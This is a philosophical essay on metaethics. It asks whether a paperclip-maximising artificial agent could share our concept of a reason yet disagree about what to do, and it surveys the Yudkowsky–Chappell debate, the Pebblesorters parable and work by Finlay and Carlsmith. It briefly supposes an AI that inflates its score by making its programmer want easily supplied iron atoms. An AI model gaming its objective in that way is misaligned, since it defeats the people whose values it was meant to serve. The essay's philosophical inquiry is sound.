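# Could a radically different artificial agent share our concept of a reason and still disagree with us about what there is reason to do?

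## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what people are doing when they judge that someone ought to do something, and what, if anything, could make such a judgment true. Disagreement is one of its old problems. Two people may agree on all the ordinary facts and still give opposite answers to a moral question, and philosophers dispute whether such people hold conflicting beliefs or merely want different things. The problem is more acute with an artificial agent, because its desires need not overlap with ours at all.

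Suppose an artificial agent wants only paperclips and sincerely judges that there is most reason to make them. It could melt down a bridge that a town depends on and turn the steel into paperclips. The agent and a human both know how many paperclips the steel would yield, what losing the bridge would do to the town, and everything about each other's desires. When asked what there is most reason for the agent to do, the agent says to melt the bridge and the human says to leave it standing.

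To disagree, we and the artificial agent must be answering a question about the same act by the same agent. If each of us were describing only our own reasons, both answers could be true, just as two diners can have reason to order different dishes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, holds that a paperclip-making machine and a human do not disagree about anything, because he thinks "should" refers to whatever the speaker's own values pick out. In a 2011 online exchange, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that "such a radically different agent could share our normative concepts", including "our aspiration to a mind-independent standard", and still disagree with us about what falls under those concepts. He wrote that each side could know all about the other's desires and yet "one (or both) of us might be wrong".

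Chappell claims only that an agent with alien desires *could* have thoughts about what it ought to do, so a single possible case would be enough to establish his claim. He does not think that all intelligent agents will come to share our values. When a correspondent described a machine that turns the matter around it into computers to search for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and that never comes to care about killing babies, Chappell agreed that convergence on our values was "obviously false". He also does not think that every intelligent agent has normative concepts. The Goldbach machine might plan brilliantly without ever having a thought about what it ought to do.

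### Reasons, desires, concepts and standards

A normative judgment concerns what there is reason to do, want or believe, and a descriptive one concerns how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* opens with someone who thinks they shouldn't drink another Dr Pepper, as they've already had two. The judgment that they've had two is descriptive, and the judgment that they shouldn't have a third is normative. In the paperclip case, "melting the bridge would yield forty million paperclips" is descriptive, and so is "melting the bridge would best satisfy the agent's desires". "There is most reason to melt the bridge" is normative.

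Chappell's correspondents called an agent rational when it maximised expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible results, weighted by their probabilities, score best by the agent's own goals. For Chappell, "maximises expected utility" only describes how an agent chooses. When he called a decision irrational, he was criticising it, as one does by calling it "foolish" or "crazy", and he thought this sense of the word had no definition. He said he could not help anyone who never had thoughts of this kind, so his case depends on readers recognising that they already have the concept.

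Some uses of "ought" and "reason" are less authoritative than the one at issue. A chess player has a reason to castle early, but someone who does not care about chess can ignore it. Tristram McPherson's *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* describes practical norms as the ones that settle what to do, unlike norms such as those of etiquette. The paperclip agent's judgment has to be practical in this sense. If the agent were only reporting the rules of a paperclip game, the human could accept everything it said and still think the agent should leave the bridge alone.

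A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. There are also reasons to want and to believe things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason outweighs the other, and what one has "most reason" to do is the result of that weighing.

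A desire is a state of mind that moves someone to act, and it can explain an action without counting in its favour. An archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag in the mistaken belief that this will serve his indefensible ends. His beliefs and desires explain his action, but nothing justifies it. Galahad is wrong about means as well as ends, whereas the paperclip agent knows exactly how to get what it wants. If its judgment about the bridge is mistaken, it must be wrong about what is worth doing.

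None of this refutes the view that reasons come from desires. Suppose there will be dancing at a party and Ronnie wants to dance. On the desire-based view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go because going would help him do something he wants to do. On a value-based view, it is a reason only if going would achieve something good. Both are theories about what makes a consideration count in favour of an action, and a desire-based theorist need not think that the word "reason" means "desire". Chappell rejects subjectivism about reasons, the view that all of an agent's reasons derive from its own desires or from what it would want under idealised conditions.

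A concept is a way of thinking of something, and its reference is the thing or property it picks out. People had the concept of water long before anyone had the concept of H2O, although both refer to the same substance. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no moral concept is equivalent to a concept of something natural, such as pain, because a person who fully understands both can still wonder whether something painful is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves it possible that badness and painfulness are one property under two concepts. Reference-fixing is whatever makes a concept pick out one thing and not another, and Yudkowsky holds that the speaker's values do this.

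A verdict is a judgment that a concept applies to a particular act or outcome, or to a kind of act or outcome. Jurors who share the concept of murder can still disagree about whether the defendant committed murder.

A standard for reasons is "mind-independent" if no one's desires, beliefs or dispositions make it correct. People often confuse this with everyone agreeing on the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* contrasts two facts about a diamond, that it is carbon and that it is worth $1000. Everyone may agree on both. But if everyone came to think the diamond was worth less, it would be worth less, whereas if everyone came to think it was not carbon, they would be wrong. So agreement among all agents would not make a standard mind-independent, and the paperclip agent's dissent does not show that there is no mind-independent standard.

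Many ordinary reasons still involve minds. For example, the fact that an act would hurt someone is a fact about a mind, and it is a reason not to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Russ Shafer-Landau, handles such cases by focusing on what makes the underlying principle correct. A utilitarian thinks that right and wrong depend entirely on happiness, which is mental, but can consistently hold that this principle is correct whatever anyone thinks of it. A standard would still depend on a mind if it were correct because of what some agent would want after ideal reflection, since Terence Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, defines a stance as an attitude "whether actual or counterfactual".

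Chappell assumes that our concept aims at a mind-independent standard. That may be true of his own concept, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is "radically unclear" how far common sense treats moral facts as objective. Many surveys on this question seem to have measured instead whether people think moral claims hold for everyone alike.

### The argument in steps

In this report, two verdicts contradict each other if they cannot both be true. They may both be false, for example if there is most reason to do some third thing with the bridge.

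1. An agent with very different desires can have our concept of a reason. This depends on what a thinker must be able to do, and perhaps must be moved by, in order to have the concept at all.
2. Having the concept does not fix the verdicts. Thought experiments about communities that apply "ought" to different things bear on this, as do surveys of how people respond to them and theories of how much agreement a shared concept requires.
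3. When such agents give opposite verdicts on the same act, they contradict each other. The considerations here are whether contradiction requires a shared concept, what could make both agents' words refer to the same thing, and whether a clash of attitudes would explain the conflict just as well.
4. No body of facts about their desires settles who is right. This turns on what an agent can still get wrong when it knows its own desires completely, and on whether a fully coherent agent can want what it has reason not to want.
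5. So an account on which the speaker's desires fix what "ought" refers to is not an account of our concept. The inference is only as good as the four steps before it, and a defender of such an account will try to explain the appearance of contradiction in some other way.

To see how the conclusion follows, suppose that the speaker's desires do fix the reference. Let *P* be the property that "most reason" picks out when the paperclip agent uses it, roughly that of leading to the most paperclips, and let *H* be the property it picks out when the human uses it. Melting the bridge has *P*, so the agent's verdict is true. Suppose also that leaving the bridge standing has *H*, so that the human's verdict is true. Since both verdicts are true, they don't contradict each other, and step 3 is false. Anyone who knew both sets of desires could work this out, and no question would remain about which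 of the two was right, which conflicts with step 4.

On this supposition, the human and the paperclip agent are like Jen and Mark, two speakers in *Defining Moral Realism* (Foster and Schroeder 2022). Jen and Mark both accept that "wrong" is synonymous with "fails to maximize happiness". Mark says that this makes moral realism true, while Jen, who uses "realism" more strictly, says that moral realism is not true. They disagree only about how to use the word "realism". Chappell objects that the human and the paperclip agent are not like Jen and Mark.

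He supports this with an intuition about human beings. Bob is stubbornly against abortion, Jane is stubbornly in favour, and no further information would move either of them, yet it seems plainly mistaken to conclude that they don't really disagree. But Bob and Jane presumably learned the word "wrong" from the same community and have used it with each other all their lives, which is good evidence that they mean the same thing by it. The intuition is weaker for the paperclip agent, which may have no such history with us. A correspondent asked Chappell what distinguishes a disagreement that nothing could ever resolve from two people talking past each other, and step 3 requires an answer.

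Yudkowsky's account still allows another kind of conflict, in which the human wants the bridge to stand, the agent wants the steel, and they cannot both get what they want. Chappell grants this and calls it disagreement in attitude, but he finds no disagreement in judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* gives the realist's reasoning that seeing people as disagreeing, and not merely as differing, seems to require holding that their claims contradict each other. It also gives the reply of noncognitivists, including expressivists, who take normative judgments to be fundamentally practical attitudes such as plans or preferences. They answer that moral disagreement does not require conflicting descriptions of the world.

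Step 3 would not exclude every account that ties "ought" to desires. Suppose that "ought", whoever used it, referred to what human beings would want on reflection. The human and the paperclip agent would then contradict each other, and the agent would be wrong. Only step 4 counts against this proposal, and it can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, someone who knew all about the desires could still intelligibly wonder who was right. This is fairly easy to accept, but it may be too weak to count against Yudkowsky's account, since a word can refer to a property without its users being able to tell this from the concept alone, as "water" referred to H2O. On the stronger reading, the desires do not in fact determine the answer. This would exclude Yudkowsky's account, but a subjectivist about reasons denies it. Chappell needs the stronger reading to support his claim that a mind-independent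 standard is involved, so step 4 is the most contested premise.

### What the conclusion leaves open

Even if all five steps hold, they establish something only about our concept, not about whether anything in the world fits it. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, distinguishes whether moral claims are meant to describe moral facts from whether they ever succeed. Chappell's conclusion is about the first kind of issue, so discovering that there are no normative facts would not refute it. An atheist can likewise understand "God exists" as a real claim about the world and hold that it is untrue.

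One correspondent in the online exchange conflated the issues. He or she defended Yudkowsky by arguing that no metaethics could be as objective as Chappell wanted, because information about morality is found only in minds. Chappell replied that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to an error theory, the view that we try to describe normative facts when we make normative judgments, but there are no such facts. He thought that if nothing in the world meets our concept's standard, then there are no normative facts, and our concept remains the same.

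## Yudkowsky's account: "should" refers to what the speaker's own values pick out

Yudkowsky explained his view of morality mainly in the *Metaethics Sequence*, a series of blog posts written between June and August 2008. He wanted to explain how murder could remain wrong whatever anyone came to want, without assuming that morality has a source outside human beings. If he succeeded, much of what leads people to believe in a mind-independent moral standard does not support its existence.

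### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a parable about the Pebblesorters, a species that cares only about making heaps of the correct size. They eat, mate and work for the sake of heaps. They feel sure that 23 and 29 are correct sizes but can't explain why. The sizes they settle on are all prime numbers, though none of them has worked this out.

A leader called Biko once proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect, and in the end they scattered every such heap, including Biko's original, which consisted of 91 gemstones. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19. Both sides found this persuasive, and they were right to, because 103 times 19 is 1957. (Biko's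 91 is 7 times 13.)

So the Pebblesorters make real mistakes and have real disagreements, some of which they can settle by argument. This requires only arithmetic and a shared concern for prime-numbered heaps. If every Pebblesorter came to love heaps of 91, 91 would still be 7 times 13, and so not prime. Facts about their minds explain only why they use "correct" for prime-numbered heaps rather than some other kind.

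The Pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligences, and most of them expect a superintelligence to see immediately that a heap of 8 is incorrect. A minority, the Heap Relativists, warn that it might decide in favour of 8 and would be no more wrong than anyone else. On Yudkowsky's account, the relativists are right about what the machine might do but wrong to think that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would easily work out that the Pebblesorters had primes in mind. It probably would, but it could then predict all their verdicts without wanting to build any heaps.

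The parable is less helpful for understanding what "correct" means to a Pebblesorter. Having a prime number of pebbles is a descriptive property. A Pebblesorter who learned about factors might still wonder whether prime-numbered heaps are the ones to build, which seems to be a different question from whether prime numbers are prime.

### "Right" as a computation

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from how people plan. Suppose a train is heading for a child on the tracks and a switch would stop it. If we should flip the switch, we should also pull a string that flips it, and press a button that pulls the string. A simple planning machine could reason in the same way, starting from outcomes in which the child lives and labeling every step that leads to one of them "should". The machine's label would stand for "leads to the child living".

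Humans care about much more than one child, so when a human says "should", the word refers to an enormous computation. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives, among many other things. It also includes the arguments that would change the speaker's mind if he or she heard them. Nobody could write this computation down. Yudkowsky means the procedure itself, in the way that long division is a procedure, and not any particular brain that carries it out.

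Yudkowsky compares rightness to a remainder. Suppose our brains automatically sorted groups of objects by the remainder after dividing their number by five, so that 17 objects looked to us like 2 objects. It would be true that 17 objects have a remainder of 2, and someone who thought it was 3 would be wrong, even though the remainder is not an extra physical property of the group, like electric charge.

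Yudkowsky thinks that killing would still be wrong even if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people. He explains this by distinguishing two ways of using the word "sexy". It might mean "attractive to whoever is judging", in which case we need to know both the judge and the object to apply it. Or it might name one particular taste, in which case we need to know only the object. He uses "right" in the second way, to name one particular computation. The pill would not alter that computation, but would stop it from controlling what he did.

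The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler summary, that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected it in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). He imagined an AI that scores the world by multiplying how much there is of a thing by how strongly its programmer wants it. The AI can raise the score by making the programmer strongly want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms. We don't regard that as a good future, so "right" can't mean "whatever we end up wanting".

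Yudkowsky also compared two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", one works out the sum of 2 and 3, and the other works out what it is about to display. The second calculator can't be wrong, because whatever it displays is the answer to its question. He thinks we are like the first calculator, except that we can't read the question we are built to answer.

Ord then asked about Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that Mary's "should" refers to what she would value after hearing the arguments, so she can be badly wrong now. He counts a change of values that comes from learning a fact but not one that comes from a drug, and he says that this is itself a moral judgment, which one has to make from the values one starts with. Another commenter said that people commonly call this position moral relativism.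 Yudkowsky denied being a relativist, but he conceded in *The Meaning of Right* that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind.

### Disagreement and the paperclip maximiser

Chappell raised his objection as early as 2008. In his example, Bob says that abortion is wrong, Sally says that it isn't, and Bob's own norms prohibit it. Chappell couldn't see what Sally could be denying if Bob's claim is true just when Bob's norms prohibit abortion.

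Yudkowsky replied in a post that two people can disagree only if they are referring to the same thing and could be wrong about it. He thought Chappell had ruled out error by treating Bob's morality as a list of verdicts that Bob can simply read off. The output of a computation, however, may not be obvious from its description. For example, one Turing machine with six states and two symbols can be described in a few lines, but it writes about 4.64 × 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it halts. Bob's morality is likewise a compact specification, and he may never have worked out what it implies about abortion.

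Bob can get it wrong in many ways. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive. His idea of a person may rest on a confusion about consciousness. He may have decided to give his Christian upbringing no weight, without noticing that it still distorts his judgment. Sally may make similar mistakes. If their computations are similar enough to give the same answer about abortion, Bob and Sally are disagreeing about what that answer is. Yudkowsky recommends that people assume this similarity until they have evidence against it. He thinks that even a psychopath who would take a cure for his condition once fully informed shares a moral frame of reference with us.

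Yudkowsky does not extend this to paperclip maximisers. When a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser do different things, they are "just different optimization processes". To disagree about which algorithm should direct their actions, the two machines would have to mean the same thing by "should". His dispute with Chappell is mostly about whether "should" has any meaning they could share once every particular criterion is taken out of it. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves nothing for the machines to disagree about, while Chappell thinks it leaves the thought of what there is reason to do.

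In a 2012 post, Yudkowsky went further and asked what would happen if someone rewired his sense of mathematical elegance to respond to proofs whose words contain many vowels. He thinks the feeling would no longer be about elegance, so he would not have gained a new opinion about which proofs are elegant. Likewise, he thinks a paperclip maximiser computes something else, which he calls "clippyflurph", rather than reaching a strange answer about what is justified. So he would deny that the paperclip agent judges that there is *most reason* to melt the bridge.

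This is plausible for a machine that, like the Goldbach machine, only calculates how to achieve its goal. But Chappell needs only one possible agent that asks what it has reason to do and answers "make paperclips", and the vowel example does not show that such an agent is impossible. The example would be harder to judge if the rewired mathematician kept giving arguments for his choice of proofs, criticised colleagues for choosing short ones, and sometimes worried that he was mistaken.

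### Chappell's reconstruction

In 2011 Chappell restated the view in the vocabulary of the philosophy of language, as two claims:

1. "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things in the world such as survival, friendship and freedom.
2. The first claim is true because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would desire them under suitable idealisation.

Desires appear only in the second claim. They explain how the word came to refer to X, Y and Z, but they are not part of what it refers to. If I say it is right to rescue the child, I am talking about the child, not my desires.

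Chappell then treats "right" as a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid because it still refers to Franklin when we describe a situation in which he invented nothing. "The inventor of bifocals" also refers to Franklin, but it is not rigid, because if a Dutch optician had invented them first, the inventor of bifocals would have been the optician. Many philosophers think "water" is also rigid. On their view, if some other liquid had filled the rivers and quenched our thirst, that liquid would not have been water.

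Suppose a human considers a world in which she wants to kill people. The table shows whether "murder is right" is true, depending on who says it and which world it describes.

| Speaker | Describing the world as it is | Describing a world in which the human wants to kill |
|---|---|---|
| The human with her present values | False | False |
| The human if she had always wanted to kill | True | True |

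A speaker's present values fix what "right" refers to when she uses it, even when she describes a world where her murderous counterpart has different values. Murder is therefore still wrong in that world. But the counterpart's values fix a different reference for "right" when the counterpart uses it. Chappell says that the counterpart speaks a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" is true.

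The paperclip agent belongs in a further row. The agent uses "right" to refer to the paperclip property *P*, and the human uses it to refer to her own property *H*, so both speak truly when the agent says "clipping is right" and the human says "clipping isn't right". Each can consistently add that their claim would still be true if their desires changed. The two claims conflict no more than "a bank is a good place for money" and "a bank is a good place for fishing".

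Chappell thought this theory had advantages over the simple view that "right" means "what I want". It doesn't imply that we could make the world better by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy, so it avoids the problem of the iron atoms. It also requires only properties that the sciences could describe.

Yudkowsky had doubts about the label "rigid designation". In his 2012 post, he discussed three people who find a pie, one of whom, Zaire, wants all of it and would define "fair" accordingly. Yudkowsky held that fairness in so simple a case is the procedure of dividing the pie equally. He took "rigid designation" to mean that the sound "fair" must refer to that procedure, and he thought this was a mistake. Someone who hears "numbers" and thinks of geometry has only connected the sound with a different subject, without saying anything false. He cared about the procedure, not the word.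 He also believed that everything consists of physics and logic, and he wanted someone to explain "designation" in those terms before he relied on it.

Commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the term. Calling "George Washington" rigid means that the name, as we use it, refers to the same man when we describe other possible situations, though other people may use it for someone else. Chappell then explained that he had introduced rigidity only to show how desires could fix the reference of "right" without being what morality is about. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded good to him, but he still wanted an account that didn't use the notion of reference and preferred to ask how moral concepts came to move us. He mostly objected to the terminology, so the reconstruction seems a fair basis for discussing his view.

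### Chappell's objections and the replies

Chappell made three objections to the theory he had reconstructed.

**It rules out fundamental disagreement.** Chappell takes it as given that people who share the concept of a reason can disagree fundamentally. Several commenters answered that Yudkowsky can explain why this seems possible. People don't know their own values well, so two people with the same values may argue for years. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had described a computation with unknown outputs, not the fixed set of goods that Chappell attributed to him. Chappell replied that the computation allows more disagreement, but only of a superficial kind, such as disagreement about the best means to an agreed end. No disagreement could remain if both parties were logically omniscient, meaning that they knew everything that follows from what they know.

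He compared Yudkowsky's "right" to the word "I". If you say "I am tall" and I answer "No, I am not tall", I have not contradicted you. The comparison is good because "I" is also rigid. When you say "I might have been born in France", you are talking about yourself in that other situation, no matter who might have been speaking there. Rigidity keeps a word's reference the same when one speaker describes different situations, but it doesn't make two speakers refer to the same thing.

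One commenter accused Chappell of begging the question. We can easily imagine intelligent people disagreeing about abortion, the commenter wrote, but Chappell had replaced "intelligent" with "omniscient" and assumed that the disagreement would survive. The complaint is fair, because our experience of moral argument comes entirely from people who are ignorant of a great deal. Chappell replied that he was only describing what people mean, and that ordinary speakers have some idea of what their own words mean. He thought saying that morality exists "as a computation" was like saying that the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother".

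The commenter replied that we often keep using a word for things that have lost a feature that once seemed essential. If cars lost their wheels and began to fly, we might still call them cars. Chappell needs the aspiration to a mind-independent standard to be essential to the concept, as magic is to the tooth fairy, rather than dispensable, as wheels may be to a car. His own sense of the concept supports this, but the commenter's differed, and neither offered evidence about how other people understand it.

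**It makes agents infallible about their fundamental values.** If my values fix what "right" refers to, then I can know without investigation that my fundamental values are right. The reply in the thread was that an agent may be mistaken about what its values are. Chappell accepted this but thought it missed the point, because an agent with no idea what its fundamental values were could still be certain that they were right. He finds that implausible.

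Another commenter said Yudkowsky would accept this consequence for an AI with a simple goal and full access to its own code. Such an AI could be sure of what was "that-AI-right". Someone else objected that Yudkowsky would never say the AI was right. Both were correct about the theory, because the AI would be certain of something true in its own language, and we could truly say in ours that it was not doing what is right.

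Chappell thinks that our preferences would play no part in determining what "right" refers to in an adequately objective theory. He says we can coherently doubt whether even the values we would have after ideal reflection are on the right track. He connects this with Moore's argument about painfulness and badness.

Yudkowsky replies to Moore in *The Meaning of Right* that "right" and "that big function" are two ways of pointing to a single computation. We can't inspect the computation, so it seems a real question whether what it favours is right. If we could write it out in full and substitute it for both expressions, the question would become whether A is A. This explains why the doubt seems intelligible to us, but it doesn't show that the doubt would disappear for someone who could inspect everything. Chappell believes it would not, though this is difficult to test because nobody has been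 in that position.

One commenter in 2008 suspected that Chappell had only moved the problem, because if the pencil maximiser is "unreasonable" only for lacking Chappell's values, then "reasonable" is as parochial as Yudkowsky's "right". Chappell replied that he did not define "reasonable" by his own values, which might themselves be unreasonable. He treated it as a basic notion and pointed out that we also need it for beliefs. An agent might revise its beliefs flawlessly in response to evidence but start by assuming that whatever has always happened is about to stop. We would call it unreasonable, although it has made no error in calculation. The example helps Chappell only if reasons for desires are like reasons for beliefs, which a subjectivist will deny.

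A more practical commenter said he would be content with an AI that followed his values, whether or not they were "right" by some further criterion. That may be a good reason to build such an AI, but it isn't evidence about what "right" means.

### What the paperclip agent can say about us

On Yudkowsky's theory, the human can strongly condemn the paperclip agent. She can say that paperclips are not worth a town's bridge, and would not be even if she came to want nothing else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds views of this kind fairly plausible, points out that the agent can likewise say that a town is not worth forty million paperclips, and would not be even if the agent came to love towns.

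Carlsmith imagines the human and the agent arriving at an empty planet. The human wants to make it a utopia, the agent wants to turn it into paperclips, and neither will share or trade. Someone who took neither side would see no more difference between them than between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser.

Yudkowsky anticipates the worry that, on his account, helping people is not *really* better than making paperclips. He answers that anyone who raises this worry must mean something by "really better", and that once we spell out what that is, helping people will qualify. This is a good answer to someone who concludes that nothing matters. But the agent could give the same answer with its own word in place of "better", so the two positions remain symmetrical. Whether that is a defect depends on whether using our concept of a reason commits us to saying that it is better than the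 agent's, or only that it is ours.

Carlsmith's main concern is authority. He describes a group of men kicking a homeless man for fun, and a passer-by who tells them to stop. The passer-by is giving a command, not informing them that they would regret this on reflection. The passer-by seems to have the standing to give that command, but if there are only different agents with different values, it is hard to see where that standing comes from.

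But Carlsmith does not think that a mind-independent standard would solve the problem on its own. If the one true standard were to maximise pleasure, the passer-by could tell the men that they were failing to maximise pleasure, but this would still be information and not a command. Carlsmith suggests that some of the authority may come from norms that agents with very different values all have reason to uphold, because such norms let each agent pursue its own ends in peace. He admits that this does not fully capture his reaction to the beating. So the problem of authority supports Chappell less clearly than it first appears to.

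### If human values do not cohere

Yudkowsky identifies rightness with the morality a person would have after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". He told one commenter that humans are not very coherent to begin with, and that they might settle on different values if they heard things in a different order. Suppose Mary would come to care about everyone equally if she heard one argument first, but only about her family if she heard another first. Then her present values don't determine which outcome her word "right" refers to.

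One critic concluded that on Yudkowsky's theory "right" might refer to nothing, and counted this against the theory. He thought the question of what is right should be meaningful even if human values turned out to be a muddle. An error theorist also holds that nothing fits our concept, but thinks this is because no fact could meet its standard. On Yudkowsky's theory, "right" would fail to refer because of an accident of human psychology.

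In discussing how an AI should work out what people value, Yudkowsky suggested considering every order in which they might hear the arguments and checking how far the results agree. This might limit the problem, because "right" could keep its reference wherever every order leads to the same verdict, as presumably happens with murder. It would have no settled application where different orders lead to different verdicts, as may well happen with abortion. Bob and Sally would then have no common answer to be right or wrong about. The paperclip agent would not have this problem, because it wants only one thing.

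## What an agent needs in order to have the concept of a reason

Chappell's argument begins with the claim that an agent with desires very different from ours could have our concept of a reason. This depends on what a thinker needs in order to have the concept. If very little is needed, a chess program might have it. But an agent that wants only paperclips could not have it if the requirements include human concerns, such as care for the people of a town.

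### Four artificial agents

One of Chappell's correspondents imagined a machine that wants to write the first 1,000 Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, except for the 137th. If someone tells the machine that the omission is arbitrary and that it should make its desires more consistent, it ignores the criticism, because listening would not help it write the numbers. This may well maximise the machine's expected utility, but Chappell thinks that only describes how it chooses. The machine could maximise expected utility without ever having wondered whether there is any reason to leave out the 137th number.

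The example is ambiguous, though. The machine would wave the critic off whether it had understood the criticism and judged that it had good reason to skip the number, or had only calculated that a conversation would delay its work.

Behaviour is just as poor a guide in the case of the bridge. Each of the agents in this table melts it down.

| Agent | What it thinks about the bridge | Does it have our concept of a reason? |
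|---|---|---|
| The planner | Melting it would yield the most paperclips | No |
| The paperclip agent | There is most reason to melt it | Yes, if Chappell is right |
| The indifferent agent | There is most reason to leave it standing, which does not move the agent at all | Philosophers disagree |
| The relabeller | It "ought" to melt it, where "ought" means "would yield the most paperclips" | No |

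Chappell's claim is about the paperclip agent. The planner has no opinion about reasons, so we have nothing to dispute, and the indifferent agent shares our opinion. The relabeller says "I ought to melt the bridge", but by this it means something we also believe.

The relabeller and the paperclip agent may be hard to tell apart, because both would say that an agent ought always to do what yields the most paperclips. For the relabeller, this is as trivial as saying that triangles have three sides. The paperclip agent would regard it as an opinion that someone could reject, and would think that we reject it.

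### A role in deliberation

Philosophers often agree about what people do with normative judgments, even when they disagree about what those judgments are. Finlay (2019), in *Defining Normativity*, describes them as roughly the judgments we try to reach to close our deliberation, and on which we directly base our decisions. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which a hotel is on fire and the only way out is through a second-storey window. A guest concludes "I ought to jump", and jumps.

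David Enoch and Allan Gibbard both connect normative concepts to deciding what to do, despite their different accounts of normativity. Enoch thinks that normative facts are unlike any natural facts, and that a person who uses no normative concepts is not deliberating at all. Gibbard thinks that normative judgments are something like plans, and that they just are judgments about what to do.

The planner seems to do something similar. It ranks its options by how many paperclips each would yield, and the ranking ends its calculation and leads it to act. But a chess program also ranks moves and plays the best one, without any view about whether the move is worth making. If ending a calculation were enough for having the concept of a reason, the concept would be far too easy to have. Enoch could answer that the planner is not really deliberating. He may be right, but he thinks so because deliberation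 already involves normative concepts, so we can't use it as an independent test of whether a machine has them.

People may not differ much from the planner most of the time. Finlay mentions several philosophers who think we typically finish deliberating by identifying our reasons without thinking of them *as* reasons. The hotel guest might notice that the stairs are burning and jump, without thinking about what he ought to do. He still has the concept of a reason, because he could use it if someone asked him whether he was right to jump.

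Finlay's own theory makes it hard to exclude the planner. He thinks a judgment about what would serve an end is fully normative when the person making it wants that end. Whether to live is not in question in the burning hotel, so the guest's "I ought to jump" is about what he has to do in order to live. It is fully normative because he wants to live. On the same account, "In order to get the most paperclips, I ought to melt the bridge" would be fully normative for a planner that wants paperclips.

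This would make the first step of Chappell's argument easy to satisfy, but it would not help him, because the human also believes that melting the bridge would produce the most paperclips and so would have no reason to dispute the planner's belief. Finlay admits that his theory has to explain how people disagree about normative questions and how they can wonder which ends to have. He offers replies to both problems elsewhere.

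Chappell's description of the concept has the opposite problem. McPherson's *Deliberative Authority and Representational Determinacy* discusses the objection that realists cannot explain the distinctive significance of normative thought in deliberation. If there is a mind-independent standard for reasons, an agent could apparently have accurate beliefs about it and treat them like beliefs about the mass of the Moon. So besides aiming at such a standard, the paperclip agent must use its beliefs about reasons to decide what to do, and wanting only paperclips doesn't prevent that.

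### A link to motivation

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max and Caroline are deciding whether to have dinner at the Alcove. Caroline mentions that it serves onion rings the size of doughnuts, and Max mentions that it is hard to park there. Each feels some pull in both directions, which is a sign, though perhaps an imperfect one, that both considerations really are reasons.

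Some philosophers think it is part of the concept of a reason that anyone who judges that there is a reason to do something must be at least slightly inclined to do it. But this connection to motivation cannot be the whole concept, because a thought can motivate someone without being about reasons. Finlay (2006), in *The Reasons That Matter*, imagines Annie, whose thoughts of horses always make her want to jump off a cliff.

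The hard case for the proposed connection is the amoralist, a person who judges that certain acts are wrong and does not care. Some philosophers think that such people are possible, and that they have the same thoughts about right and wrong as everyone else but lack the concern. Others reply that the amoralist is only reporting what other people call "wrong", not judging that anything is wrong. We do speak this way about etiquette. Someone trying to insult his dinner companions knows which remarks etiquette forbids, and may see no reason to avoid them.

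Finlay takes a position between these two. He allows that an amoralist's moral judgments may have the same content as ours, but he classes them with judgments about what the rules of a game require, because the amoralist has no desire that makes them matter to him. He counts a committed mafioso's judgments about what he owes the family as fully normative.

It is easier to imagine someone who is indifferent to morality than someone who is indifferent to reasons in general. A person can think that lying is morally wrong but that morality is not very important. The indifferent agent in the table is stranger, because it thinks that, all things considered, there is most reason to leave the bridge standing, yet it has no inclination to do so. People who act against their better judgment usually feel some inclination to follow it.

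The paperclip agent is moved to do what it thinks there is most reason to do, but its judgments about reasons may play no part in moving it. Suppose it stopped thinking that it had most reason to melt the bridge, but went on melting it just as eagerly. Its earlier judgment would then have made no difference to what it did, since its desire for paperclips would have led it to melt the bridge anyway. If having the concept of a reason requires being moved by one's judgments about reasons, then the agent must be able to want something other than paperclips if it came to think that something else was worth doing. "It wants only paperclips" would then have to describe its present desires, which a change of judgment could alter.

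An agent whose beliefs about reasons can give it new desires seems possible, though it differs from the usual paperclip maximiser, whose goal is fixed. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a belief about a reason cannot motivate someone who doesn't already have a suitable desire. Finlay replies that motivation is a matter of psychological causes, and that there is neither proof nor adequate evidence that a belief could not cause a new desire. A designer might even build a machine in which beliefs about reasons regularly cause new desires.

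### Doubting one's own goals

Chappell thinks that when we use the concept of a reason, we aim at a standard outside ourselves. Anyone who has the concept must therefore be able to understand the suggestion that their own goals are mistaken, even if they know all the relevant facts and their goals are consistent. Finlay describes a driver, Jill, who has a strong urge to ram a car that has just cut her off. She may admit the urge but deny that she has any reason to act on it. This ordinary thought requires her to distinguish what she wants from what there is reason to do.

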